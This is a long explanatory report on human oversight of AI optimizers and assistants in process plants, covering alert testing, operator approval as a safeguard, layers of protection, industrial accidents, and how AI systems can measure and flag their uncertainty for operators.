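Operators can test an alert by leaving the machine running, since a repair hides whether the alert was right. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2025) gives the example of an operator whose system recommends replacing a pump because its pressure is fluctuating. The operator keeps a spare ready and ignores the alert to see how long the pump lasts. Herrmann notes that new predictive maintenance systems often give many false alarms, so staff most need to learn how reliable the alerts are when a system is new.

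A spare pump makes the test less disruptive, but the test is safe only if the plant can also tolerate the failure. In the acetone plant, an operator might reasonably leave a flagged feed pump running if the standby pump starts quickly, a failed pump cannot leak or damage other equipment, and someone is monitoring the vibration with a clear limit for stopping. Nobody should run this test on the emergency cooling valve, which the plant needs when the reactor reaches 348 K. The valve may seem fine for months because it has not had to open, then fail the first time it is needed.

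An operator learns little about an alert system from one flagged pump that survives. If 15% of alerts are right, a flagged pump will survive 85% of the time, and even if half are right, it will survive half the time. Ten survivors out of ten flagged pumps would be much more informative, because that would happen about 20% of the time in the first case and only about 0.1% of the time in the second. The operator also has to decide in advance how long a pump must last to count as a survivor, because a pump that fails on day 40 does not confirm a forecast of failure within 30 days.

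If operators choose which alerts to ignore, they will pick the ones they already doubt, and if their doubts are well founded, the system will look less reliable than it is. A fairer test would exclude every machine whose failure could be dangerous or expensive, then choose at random from the rest. The results would apply only to the kinds of machines left in the test, but they would not depend on the operators' expectations.

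Herrmann also describes a safer method, replaying old cases. The operator raises the threshold for pressure fluctuations and checks whether the system would still have flagged pumps that did fail. This puts no equipment at risk and shows how many useful alerts the new threshold would lose. It is worse at showing how many false alerts the plant would avoid, because many flagged pumps were repaired before anyone could see whether they would fail. Any change the operator makes to the live system expires automatically, so nobody has to remember to restore the old threshold. Automatic expiry would have helped at the refinery where operators gradually tightened the optimizer's limits and left them that way.

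Neither method tests whether the system misses failures, which requires staff to inspect machines that it has not flagged. Random inspections are inefficient when failures are rare. In the worked example, inspecting 50 of the 941 unflagged machines would give only about a 5% chance of finding the one that is about to fail. Technicians would do better to start with machines that have few sensors, recent modifications or a history of faults the system has missed.

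## How much protection an operator's approval still provides

A plant that asks operators to approve setpoints expects them to stop the bad ones. How many they stop depends on two probabilities:

share of harmful recommendations caught = chance of a real check × chance that the check reveals the error

A real check is one that could lead the operator to reject the recommendation. Suppose the acetone reactor's optimizer makes 10 harmful recommendations a year, each of which would end in an automatic shutdown if nobody stepped in. A careful operator does a real check on 90% of them and finds the error in 90% of those checks. This operator stops 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the harmful recommendations, or 8.1 a year, and lets 1.9 through. An operator who mostly defers does a real check on only 30%, and does it more hastily, finding the error 60% of the time. That operator stops 18%, or 1.8 a year, and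 lets 8.2 through.

All the inputs in the reactor example are illustrative, including these. The commission-error rates from experiments vary too widely to use here, and a plant would need its own estimate, for example from seeded errors.

Either of the two probabilities can be low on its own, since some of Manzey's students opened every reading they needed and still missed the error. In the reactor example, the deferring operator would catch 5.4 harmful recommendations a year by checking as often as the careful one, even with no better checks, but only 2.7 by checking better at the old frequency. The probability of a check used in the formula should be the one for harmful recommendations specifically. Operators may check those more often than average because they look odd, or less often because they tend to arrive when the plant is busy.

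### Layers of protection

Some harmful setpoints will get past even a careful operator, so plants have further safeguards. Engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often all of them would fail together:

accidents a year = initiating events a year × chance that safeguard 1 fails × chance that safeguard 2 fails × …

In the example, the initiating event is a harmful setpoint entering service. The next safeguard is the operator's response to an alarm, and the last is the automatic shutdown.

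The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the final report of Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, requires every protection layer to be effective by itself, independent of the initiating event and the other layers, and auditable. It treats the operators who normally control the process as part of the control system. By that standard, an operator's approval affects how often harmful setpoints enter service but isn't a protection layer. It would be a weak layer anyway, because engineers usually give a layer one "credit" for cutting risk by a factor of 10, while the careful operator's approval cuts it by a factor of about 5 and the deferring operator's by only 1.2.

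A plant can count an operator's response to an alarm as protection. HSE puts the typical probability that an operator fails to take the right action at 0.1 in a well-designed system, and at 0.01 at best, where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. A plant that claims a probability below 0.1 has to meet much stricter requirements, and HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* then classes the alarm, the operator and the equipment they use as a safety instrumented system.

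The credit comes with conditions:

- **Time:** The operator must be able to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before it is too late. Teaching material from Purdue University suggests about 20 minutes. The fuel-storage guidance tells analysts to consider how long an inexperienced operator would need.
- **Training:** The plant must have written down the correct response, and operators must have practised it. Someone must always be there to respond.
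- **Independence:** The alarm's sensor and the equipment the operator uses to respond must not be part of what has already failed.

Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, applies the last condition to a plant that draws liquid from a row of storage spheres. An operator who relies on the level reading may fail to switch away from a nearly empty sphere in time. The consultancy gives no credit for a low-level alarm that uses the same measurement, because that measurement is part of the cause. It may give credit for an alarm from a separate transmitter, which leaves the operator more than an hour to switch.

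Real analyses have often claimed the credit without justifying it. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies that British fuel-storage companies had submitted to HSE. Many did not show that their layers were independent, and the studies usually took the 0.1 from a published standard without supporting evidence. One study counted a tank gauge failure as an initiating event, then took credit for an alarm from the same gauge.

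### When the operator asks the same AI

Suppose the careful operator diagnoses alarms independently and fails to respond correctly 10% of the time, while the deferring operator asks the AI that recommended the setpoint what has gone wrong and fails 50% of the time. The table shows what happens to the 10 harmful recommendations at each stage up to the automatic shutdown.

| Illustrative figures | Careful operator | Deferring operator |
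|---|---|---|
| Harmful recommendations a year | 10 | 10 |
| Share missed at approval | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Harmful setpoints entering service | 1.9 | 8.2 |
| Chance that the alarm response fails | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Demands on the automatic shutdown a year | 0.19 | 4.1 |

The shutdown has to act about once every five years with the careful operator and once every three months with the deferring one. The rate is 22 times as high because weaker approval multiplies it by 4.3 and the weaker alarm response multiplies it by 5.

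The 0.5 is a guess, but it is close to what a standard method would give. Human-reliability analysts have long used a set of equations for how much one failure raises the chance of the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine them into one:

chance of second failure = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

Here *k* is the chance of failure if the two actions are unrelated, and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. With *k* = 0.1, the deferring operator's results would be:

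| Dependence | *a* | Chance that the alarm response fails | Demands on the shutdown a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Low | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 0.23 | 1.9 |
| High | 0.50 | 0.55 | 4.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 8.2 |

Yang and Park point out that the method's creators chose these values of *a* without a documented basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Their own early estimates, from students on a simplified nuclear simulator, range from about 0.2 to 1 for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on one or two double failures, so they do little to narrow the range. They also concern successive human actions, and the dependence from consulting the same AI twice could be stronger or weaker.

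The careful operator's 0.19 is also open to question, because it gives the same person credit for responding correctly to an alarm after missing the error that caused it. The simplest and most cautious approach in the fuel-storage guidance is to give no credit in that situation. The deferring operator would then place 4.3 times as many demands on the shutdown as the careful one (8.2 a year compared with 1.9), instead of 22 times as many. The credit would be easier to defend if a different person responded to the alarm without first asking the original operator or the AI what happened.

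A 22-fold rise in demands on the shutdown system doesn't necessarily cause 22 times as many accidents. Suppose the system develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average, and a yearly test finds and fixes any fault. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) uses a simple formula to estimate the chance that the system is out of action when needed, multiplying the yearly fault rate by half the test interval. Here that chance is 1%, so with 0.19 demands a year, the plant would have an accident about once in 530 years.

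With 4.1 demands a year arriving at random, there would be about one accident in 65 years, roughly eight times the rate with the careful operator. The same multiplication as before would give one in 24 years, which can't be right if hidden faults arise only once in 50 years. The multiplication works when demands are rare compared with tests. HSE also measures reliability differently for systems that have to act more than once a year. A plant whose operators begin to defer could cross that threshold without changing any equipment, and its safety analysis would then be out of date.

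### One faulty sensor

Safeguards can also fail together when operators are careful. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, treats such common-cause failures as a separate term:

chance that both safeguards fail = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*₁ × *q*₂

Here *c* is the chance that a single cause defeats both approval and the alarm response, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their separate chances of failure when it doesn't. For the careful operator, approval fails 19% of the time and the alarm response 10%, so both fail 1.9% of the time if the failures are independent. If one harmful recommendation in 20 has a cause that hides the error at both stages, both fail 6.8% of the time. Demands on the shutdown rise from 0.19 to 0.68 a year, and most of them come from the shared cause, so more diligence at either stage would barely reduce them.

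A faulty sensor can be such a cause. Suppose the reactor's main thermometer reads 4 K low and supplies the optimizer, the operator's screen and an alarm set at 344 K. The optimizer recommends 340 K, and the controller heats the tank until the thermometer reads 340 K, but the liquid is really at 344 K. The alarm won't sound until the liquid reaches 348 K, the same temperature at which the shutdown triggers using its own sensor. The operator can't find the error by checking the screen, because only the second thermometer would reveal it.

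Something similar happened with conventional equipment at Buncefield, a British fuel depot, in December 2005. According to *Buncefield*, the COMAH Competent Authority's official account of the causes, a tank was filling with petrol when its level gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. The control-room display and three alarms relied on that gauge, so the displayed level stopped rising and none of the alarms could sound. A separate switch should have stopped the filling, but nobody had fitted the padlock it needed to work. Petrol was overflowing by 5:37, and the vapour exploded soon after 6:00, injuring more than 40 people.

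The supervisors had come to rely on the alarms to know when to act. The fuel-storage guidance warns analysts to look for this habit, because once operators depend on a reminder, it no longer adds to their own vigilance. But closer attention might not have been enough at Buncefield. The supervisors had no direct reading of the flow in the pipeline filling the tank, and the tank's window was at or near the back of a stack on their only display screen. In the catch-rate formula, both the chance of a check and the chance that it would reveal the error were low.

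The depot also shows that an independent safeguard can be useless if nobody maintains it. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, which left the depot more dependent on a switch that didn't work. The Competent Authority notes that a later version of the gauging software could have raised an alarm when a level reading didn't match the filling data. An optimizer could make the same kind of comparison and warn the operator before recommending anything.

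Earlier that year, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) digest *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. Operators were filling a tower during a start-up. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005) reports that for nearly six hours before the explosion, a level indicator wrongly showed the liquid falling back towards normal. The liquid had actually risen to 15 times its normal level, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound, as the board's lead investigator explained in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion*. The two failures had a missed check in common. The start-up procedure required staff to check that key instruments were working, and they had not done so. Operators had also left out steps in that procedure, so the false reading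 was only part of the cause.

Neither accident involved AI, and the operators were not following recommendations. The accidents are evidence that a plausible false reading can mislead experienced staff for hours, which could also happen to an operator judging an optimizer's advice.

Accident reports leave out most of the cases in which operators prevented harm. *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013) describes two that came close to disaster. At the Vandellos nuclear plant in Spain in 1989, a turbine fire destroyed the compressed air supply that drove most of the valves, and staff restored cooling by turning the valves by hand. At Forsmark in Sweden in 2006, an electrical fault stopped two of four emergency generators from starting automatically and cut off readings from the reactor. Operators connected the generators manually after 22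 minutes.

Lackman and Söderlund chose these cases because the operators succeeded, so the cases don't show how often operators succeed in general. The staff at both plants knew that something had failed and could act without relying on the failed equipment, which suggests that operators provide the most protection under those conditions. An operator who accepts a bad setpoint from a working optimizer may have neither advantage.

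### One model for advice and diagnosis

An alarm with its own sensor and valve can still fail as a safeguard because of the same error that led to the recommendation. Suppose the optimizer's model leaves out a partly blocked vent. The optimizer recommends a setpoint of 339 K, the extra hydrogen raises the pressure, and a pressure alarm sounds. The operator asks the AI for a diagnosis. Because the model predicts normal pressure at 339 K, the AI concludes that the pressure sensor is faulty, and the operator leaves the setpoint alone.

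The fuel-storage guidance says that if a human checker uses the same information source as the person who did the task, and that information caused the error, "the check has no benefit". Similarly, Chambers says HSE would not accept credit for an alarm if the operator relies on the normal control system's sensor and display, uses equipment that belongs to another layer, or has other demands on their time. None of this guidance was written for AI advisers, but an operator who takes a diagnosis from the optimizer fails the same test of independence.

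A second opinion is valuable only if its errors differ from those of the first. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who identifies 80% of hazards and an AI that identifies 70%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards. But a person who stops looking and acts only on what the AI points out will miss 30%, more than the 20% they would have missed alone.

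Operators should therefore start their response to an alarm with something the optimizer didn't produce, such as a written procedure that directs them to a particular instrument. This needn't make the response worse. In the hardest scenario in *Managing the unexpected* (2025), people with prioritised alarms and paper procedures were more likely to succeed than people with AI decision support. The AI can still help once the operator has a diagnosis to compare with its answer.

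### Running closer to the limits

An optimizer often saves money by reducing the safety margin, as Evonik's does. Suppose a jammed valve makes a reactor heat up by 0.2 K a minute. A reactor running at 336 K would take an hour to reach the shutdown temperature of 348 K, but one running at 340 K would take only 40 minutes, leaving the operator 20 fewer minutes to notice the trend.

An alarm at 344 K still gives the operator 20 minutes before the shutdown. But a process that runs at 340 K will set off that alarm more often during harmless fluctuations, and engineers may be tempted to raise the alarm threshold. At 346 K, the operator would have only 10 minutes, half of what Purdue's material recommends, and the credit for the alarm response would be hard to justify.

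Operators may also get used to running past an alarm. Buncefield's throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and supervisors short of storage space sometimes let tanks fill past the "high" alarm and occasionally past the "high-high" alarm. That pressure came from the business, but an optimizer that always searches for the cheapest permitted operating point could create the same pressure continuously.

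### Whether a good optimizer makes up for it

An optimizer can also prevent upsets, and a plant with fewer upsets places fewer demands on its safeguards. Suppose the reactor had 20 upsets a year before the optimizer arrived, each serious enough to set off an alarm. With a 10% failure rate in the alarm response, the shutdown had to act twice a year. The optimizer prevents 10 of these upsets, which removes one demand a year, but its harmful recommendations add new ones. The two effects balance when

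harmful recommendations a year = (upsets prevented × chance that the response to an ordinary alarm fails) ÷ (share missed at approval × chance that the response to a bad setpoint fails)

This gives a limit of (10 × 0.1) ÷ (0.19 × 0.1), or about 53 harmful recommendations a year, for the careful operator and (10 × 0.1) ÷ (0.82 × 0.5), or about 2.4, for the deferring operator. If the optimizer makes one recommendation an hour, at most one in about 170 can be harmful with the careful operator, and one in 3,600 with the deferring operator. If it makes one every five minutes, the deferring operator's limit is one in 43,000.

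At 10 harmful recommendations a year, the same optimizer would make the plant with the careful operator safer, reducing total demands on the shutdown from 2 to about 1.2 a year, but make the plant with the deferring operator more dangerous, raising them to 5.1. The objection is therefore sound for a plant whose operators still check, or whose optimizer is extremely reliable, but identifying such a plant requires knowing its error and catch rates.

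The fuel-storage guidance warns that people may take less care over their work if they expect someone else to check it. Engineers might similarly tolerate a less reliable optimizer because an operator has to approve its recommendations, while the operator might approve them all because the engineers tested the optimizer.

Operators also get less practice when there are fewer upsets. Even if every recommendation were right, a rise in their failure rate on the 10 remaining upsets from 10% to 20% would cancel the safety benefit by placing two demands a year on the shutdown, as many as before the plant had an optimizer.

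## How an AI can measure and signal its uncertainty

Operators who can't check every recommendation need to know which ones to check. An AI can help by attaching an uncertainty flag to recommendations that may be unreliable, and including the reason when the software can identify it. In the acetone example, the deferring operator properly checked only 30% of harmful recommendations. Flagging most of the harmful ones could raise that share without much extra work, provided that the AI's estimate of its own reliability is sound and the operator can act on the flags.

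### Noise, thin data and unfamiliar conditions

A forecast can be uncertain because measurements are noisy. Suppose the reactor's thermometer fluctuates by half a degree and the feed varies in ways no sensor detects. Two moments that look identical to the AI can then lead to different temperatures an hour later. More data from the same sensors won't remove this scatter, though a better sensor would reduce it. The AI can learn how wide the scatter is and forecast a range, such as 337 to 339 K, instead of a single value.

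A forecast can also be uncertain because the model has too few examples, as when the plant has run at 339 K for only a few hours. Engineers can detect this by training several models on different samples of the plant's history and comparing their forecasts. If five models predict pressures within 0.05 bar of each other at 336 K but 0.6 bar apart at 339 K, the data are insufficient to determine the pressure at 339 K. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because all the models learned from the same plant. If the plant's records include no blocked vent, all five models can make the same mistake when a vent is blocked.

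When a plant enters a condition unlike anything in its records, it is useful to calculate how far that condition is from the training data. Vyas and Mercangöz measure this distance in two ways. Their software first finds the patterns in which the simulated plant's readings normally vary together. A statistic called T² measures how far the plant has moved along those patterns, and another, Q, measures how far the current readings deviate from them. For example, heating and temperature normally rise together, so T² is high when both are far above their usual values. Q is high when the temperature climbs while the heating falls, even if each reading looks normal by itself.

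Vyas and Mercangöz set the threshold for T² at 67.9 because at least 99% of their training data stayed below that level. A standard formula gave 42.1, which ordinary disturbances would have crossed too often. They use both statistics to detect faults, but the same distances could also show when an optimizer's model is operating outside its training data. A large distance means that nobody has tested the model under such conditions, though its forecast may still be right. The forecast range and the agreement between models are also less trustworthy in that case.

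### A range from past errors

When the same model produces a forecast and the range around it, the range may be too narrow. Conformal prediction instead sets the width from the model's errors on data held back from its training. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which applies the method to robot planning, scores the size of each error on a set of examples with known answers, then sets a threshold at a chosen percentile of those scores.

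Suppose a different reactor has a temperature limit of 180 °C. Engineers compare 99 held-out forecasts with the temperatures that followed and sort the errors by size, ignoring their direction. The 90th smallest is 2.4 degrees. If the next error arises in the same way as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. In 90 of those places it is no larger than 2.4 degrees, so forecasts give or take 2.4 degrees should contain the true temperature 90% of the time. In general, for *n* past errors and a permitted miss rate *α*, the error to use is the one at

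position = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up

which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

At a proposed setpoint, the model forecasts 178.5 °C, with a range of 176.1 to 180.9 °C. The software flags the recommendation because the upper end of the range is above 180 °C. A forecast of 177.5 °C with the same margin would pass, because its upper end would be 179.9 °C.

The 10% outside this range refers to errors larger than 2.4 degrees in either direction, but an operator could easily misread it as the chance of exceeding the 180 °C limit. To estimate that chance, the engineers would count how often the true temperature had exceeded the forecast by more than 1.5 degrees. If it had done so in 12 of the 99 cases, a cautious estimate would be (12 + 1) ÷ 100, or 13%. A 90% range is also too lenient for a serious hazard. A 99% range would have to use the largest of the 99 errors, and the data could not support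 a stricter range.

### Why the guarantee weakens

The 90% figure holds only while new errors resemble the old ones. Suppose deposits build up on the cooling surfaces and the reactor starts to run 1.5 degrees hotter than the model predicts. If the errors originally followed a bell curve centred on zero, the range would now contain the true temperature only about 73% of the time, though the display would look the same as before. The true temperature would be above the range 27% of the time, up from 5%.

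The optimizer can cause a similar problem in normal operation. The 99 errors came from setpoints that operators had chosen, but the optimizer searches for cheaper ones, often at the edge of past experience. It also picks the candidate with the best forecast, which may look best because the forecast is wrong. If the predicted temperature for one of 20 candidates is two degrees too low, that candidate will seem safer than it is and will be more likely to be selected. Errors are therefore likely to be larger on selected setpoints than on held-out data, so engineers should recalibrate using recommendations that the plant has carried out.

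Even in a plant that hasn't changed, the 90% is an average, like the optimizer's 98% accuracy, and the figure after a catalyst change can be much lower. Separate ranges for normal running and for the period after a change would show the difference, but each would be based on fewer past errors.

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the predicted range as results arrive, widening it after a miss and narrowing it slightly after a success. With a 90% target, one miss moves the width setting as far as nine successes move it back. *Learning to Probe LLM-Generated Controllers Online with Conformally Regularized Data Sampling* (2026) uses past error sizes in this way to predict how well a controller will perform with settings chosen by a language model. The method can follow slow drift, but it widens the range only after a miss, which is too late if the first miss causes an accident. It also needs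 accurate measurements to compare with its forecasts. If a thermometer drifts and the model learns from its readings, the recorded errors can stay small while the true errors grow.

### The formaldehyde assistant's checking rule

In the formaldehyde experiment, the assistant showed the exact nitrogen flow that its reinforcement-learning program had calculated, 5.6 cubic metres an hour, because it fell within the probabilistic model's chosen range of 4 to 7. If the program had produced 7.8, the operator would have seen only "4 to 7", with no sign that the program and the model disagreed.

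Abbas and colleagues describe this as an extra safety barrier against a black-box program. Giving the probabilistic model priority is sensible, since people can inspect it and it rests largely on physical equations. But they are wrong to call the band a "confidence interval", because nobody has estimated the probability that the right flow lies inside it, and its width depends on how the designers divided up the scale. The check is also loose, because 4.1 and 6.9 would both pass.

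Hiding the disagreement deprives the operator of a warning. A value of 7.8 might mean that the reinforcement-learning program has failed, or that a faulty flow meter has given the probabilistic model bad data. The operator could investigate either possibility, but sees only a less precise recommendation and has no reason to trust it less.

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) shows how informative a disagreement between a language model and a conventional fault classifier can be. Seven language models diagnosed 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant, first alone and then with the classifier's answer. They were right 65% of the time alone and 77% with the classifier's answer, but the classifier alone was right 83% of the time. In 295 cases, the classifier was right and the language model had been wrong alone. The language model was still wrong in 140 of those cases after seeing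 the classifier's answer.

At least one of the two original answers was right 93% of the time, so showing both would usually have presented the right diagnosis, but Kim did not test whether people would choose it. Disagreements may have been more common than they would be in a plant, because Kim picked a classifier that made enough errors to study.

The formaldehyde assistant could show the 4-to-7 band, add that another method supports a higher flow, and suggest checking the flow meter. It could leave out the figure of 7.8 in case a hurried operator enters it.

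### What a useful flag contains

A flag that reads only "low confidence" leaves the operator to find out what is wrong. Suppose that at 14:10 the acetone reactor's two thermometers read 336 and 340 K, and both readings are rising by 0.2 K a minute. The optimizer's flag could look like this:

| Part of the flag | Example |
|---|---|
| What is uncertain | Whether the reactor is at 336 or 340 K |
| Why | The thermometers differ by 4 K, and the optimizer used the lower reading |
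| Decide by | 14:40 |
| Reading that would settle it | The shutdown system's own temperature sensor |
| If nobody acts | The setpoint stays at 336 K. If the higher reading is right and the rise continues, the reactor trips at about 14:50 |

On a straight-line estimate, the reactor would heat from 340 K to the 348 K trip point in 40 minutes. A correction needs about ten minutes to work, which leaves 30 minutes to start one. The lower reading would add 20 minutes, so the flag should use the higher one. Vyas and Mercangöz, whose software makes the same kind of estimate, caution that it is a short-term indicator, not a validated prediction of when the plant will trip.

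Their software ranks the measurements by how much each contributes to T² and Q to explain why a condition is unusual. A language model can then list the evidence for and against each possible fault. A flag could also show what else a doubtful reading affects. The plant description in *Narrow and Deep* records the assumptions behind each calculated quantity, and six of these quantities depend on assumptions about the flow sensors. An operator who learned that a flow sensor was suspect could then see which other values to distrust.

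The best reading to check is one that rival explanations predict differently. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, give an example from the analysis of a shutdown in October 2025. The command to a compressor's bleed valve had fallen from 100 to 40, but the measured position had stayed near 97, which confirmed that the valve had not moved.

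A flag should show what will happen if the operator does nothing, because inaction usually has consequences once a fault has started. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop without intervention. Their software can project the next 30 minutes with and without a proposed action. In four scenarios involving a loss of condenser cooling, none of the single actions they evaluated could restore operation. The flag should then show this, so that the operator prepares for a stop instead of searching for a better setpoint.

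### Filtering, numbers, ranges and refusals

An AI can respond to uncertainty by silently filtering out weak recommendations, showing a confidence number, showing a range, or refusing to recommend anything. No experiment seems to have compared all four methods by testing them with plant operators, so the case for each rests on related evidence.

Google's data centres silently filter out doubtful recommendations, which prevents them from causing harm directly. But people can take silence to mean that nothing is wrong, as they did in the cockpit experiment, so a filter should display a notice when it removes a recommendation.

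A confidence number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the recommendations marked "80%" turn out to be right. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) warns that uncalibrated numbers could lead maintenance staff to act on wrong diagnoses or take correct ones too lightly. The paper corrects the numbers with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen using separate data. This adjusts the confidence without changing the favoured diagnosis. With two possible diagnoses and a constant of 2, for example, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%.

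Calibration alone isn't enough to help operators identify wrong recommendations. An optimizer that is right 98% of the time could mark every recommendation "98%" and be perfectly calibrated, but operators couldn't use that number to find the 20 wrong ones in 1,000. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore also measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

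A numerical confidence score could also increase deference. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADMITBench* that a wrong recommendation given with high confidence can contribute to automation bias, while staff may ignore a correct one given with low confidence. This is plausible, but they did not test it on operators. Kim cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. A precise-looking percentage might have the same effect.

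A range uses the plant's own units, so an operator can tell what might go wrong from "176.1 to 180.9 °C, limit 180" but not from "87% confident". The formaldehyde experiment does not show whether ranges make people check more, because it did not compare participants who saw a range with others who saw an exact value.

Refusal has the best experimental support. The results of Clegg, Wickens and colleagues' life-support experiment (89% of repairs right with correct advice, 66% with none and 17% with wrong advice) can be turned into a threshold for withholding advice. If *p* is the probability that the advice is right, showing it beats withholding it when

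89*p* + 17(1 − *p*) > 66

which requires *p* to be above about 68%. Manzey's better-trained students made fewer mistakes without help, and for them the break-even point was nearer 80%. The more capable the operator, the more reliable a recommendation has to be before it is worth showing. Both thresholds are rough and treat all mistakes as equally serious, so a plant would need to set its own. Misra and colleagues' evaluation framework accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid responses when the evidence is poor, so an assistant that declines to recommend a setpoint does not automatically fail.

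### Language-model assistants

Uncertainty is harder to measure in language models, which can write equally fluent answers with and without good evidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation* lists several methods, including asking the model to state its confidence as a number, having another model judge hedging words such as "probably", and using the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced.

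Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is the easiest method to add to an operator's screen, but *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) notes that this number is generated text, like the rest of the answer. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models answering ten-option questions stated an average confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. They were right 16% to 29% of the time, so the gap may be smaller for stronger models. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activity contains information about its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect, and used that information to correct the stated figure. This correction requires access to the model's internals, which a plant using a vendor's closed model typically lacks.

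Several recent industrial assistants calculate uncertainty outside the language model. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) describes one that engineers can ask how a production recipe will perform. The language model chooses which calculation to run, and conventional code returns a prediction with its standard error and a trust rating. The language model then only puts the result into words.

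Fu and Gabriel's assistant, in use at two gas power plants, helps staff trace which signals could have caused an alarm or shutdown. It declines requests outside the eight kinds it supports and asks for clarification when a name is ambiguous. One short name appears in more than 150 places in the control logic of a single unit, so if the assistant guessed, it could easily explain the wrong component. The assistant also records when a search has reached its size limit and may be incomplete. Fu and Gabriel have not measured how any of this affects operators.

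In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) tested whether language models should diagnose odd readings at all. Conventional detectors attributed the readings to a change in the process, a faulty instrument or corrupted data, or left the cause "undetermined". They were right in 90% of 260 simulated incidents. Four fairly small language models, given the same evidence, were right in 47% to 59%.

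The language models did better when they only had to explain the detectors' decision. Klymenko rated 46 of 50 sampled explanations as faithful to the evidence. But in the 26 incidents where the detectors were wrong, every explanation that passed the software's checks presented the wrong cause as the right one. Another explanation described an undetermined case as a sensor issue, which hid the uncertainty the operator needed to see. The detectors' decision should therefore appear on the screen separately from the language model's explanation.

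Having the same language model review its own actions is a poor test of uncertainty. In Vyas and Mercangöz's study, 13 of the 20 scenarios run with the smallest model ended in a plant stop when nothing reviewed its actions. The number rose to 15 when another call to the same model reviewed them. Checks based on fixed rules reduced the number to seven.

Language models also make claims without checking the plant's data. *Narrow and Deep* reports that in each live run, between 24% and 68% of one model's factual claims had no support in the evidence it had at that point. For another model, which read the plant's data at every turn, the figure was 4% to 19%. In two runs, the researchers put current readings into every prompt and asked again when the first model answered without consulting its tools. In those runs, 31% to 38% of its claims were unsupported, compared with 47% to 59% in similar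 runs without these measures. Since about a third of its claims still lacked support, each claim on the operator's screen should link to the reading behind it.

An assistant also has to distinguish between finding nothing and being unable to look. *REPORT-OPS* (2026), which tests a reporting assistant for a computing facility, treats a search with no matching records differently from a source the assistant could not reach. Of its 68 test requests, the assistant should answer 55, qualify its answer to nine and block four. In a control room, "no pressure alarms in the past hour" and "alarm log unavailable" call for different responses, but an assistant could wrongly summarize both as "no alarms found".

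### How many flags an operator can handle

Flags compete with alarms for the operator's attention. EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide to alarm systems, rates an average of up to one alarm every ten minutes in steady running as very likely to be acceptable, and one every five minutes as manageable. The stricter figure allows a total of 144 alarms and flags a day, so a plant with 120 alarms a day has room for 24 flags.

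Suppose an optimizer makes 288 recommendations a day and 2% are wrong. If it flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, operators see about 19 flags a day. A more cautious setting that flags 90% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones produces about 62. The extra 43 flags a day catch roughly one more error every two days. At ten minutes a check, they also raise the daily workload from about three hours to more than ten, so operators would probably start dismissing flags without reading them.

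*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) examines the same trade-off for language models that pass a question to a person when too many answers remain plausible. A stricter cutoff improves accuracy on the questions the model answers itself but sends more questions to the person. The analysis assumes that the person answers correctly, which is optimistic for an operator who has already reviewed dozens of flags that day.

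Plants have ways to reduce the number of flags besides accepting more risk. An optimizer does not need to flag a wide range if both ends are far from any limit and would lead to the same decision. A condition that lasts all afternoon, such as a failed sensor, needs one continuing flag instead of a new one every five minutes. Software can also wait for a signal to persist before raising a flag. Vyas and Mercangöz's monitor confirms a fault only after a statistic has exceeded its threshold in three consecutive samples. This removes brief spikes but delays the warning, so it suits slow processes better than fast ones.

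The display should reserve its strongest signals for real doubt. In the formaldehyde experiment, the box for acknowledging advice blinked whenever the assistant's suggestion changed. If an optimizer's display blinked like this every five minutes, operators would learn to ignore it, even when the blinking marked a flag.

Good flags can also encourage operators to defer to every unflagged recommendation. With 19 flags a day, the error rate among the other 269 recommendations falls from 2% to about 0.4%, which justifies lighter checking. But about one unflagged setpoint a day is still wrong, and the AI is most likely to miss errors that affect both its forecast and its uncertainty estimate.

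## How control passes back to the operator

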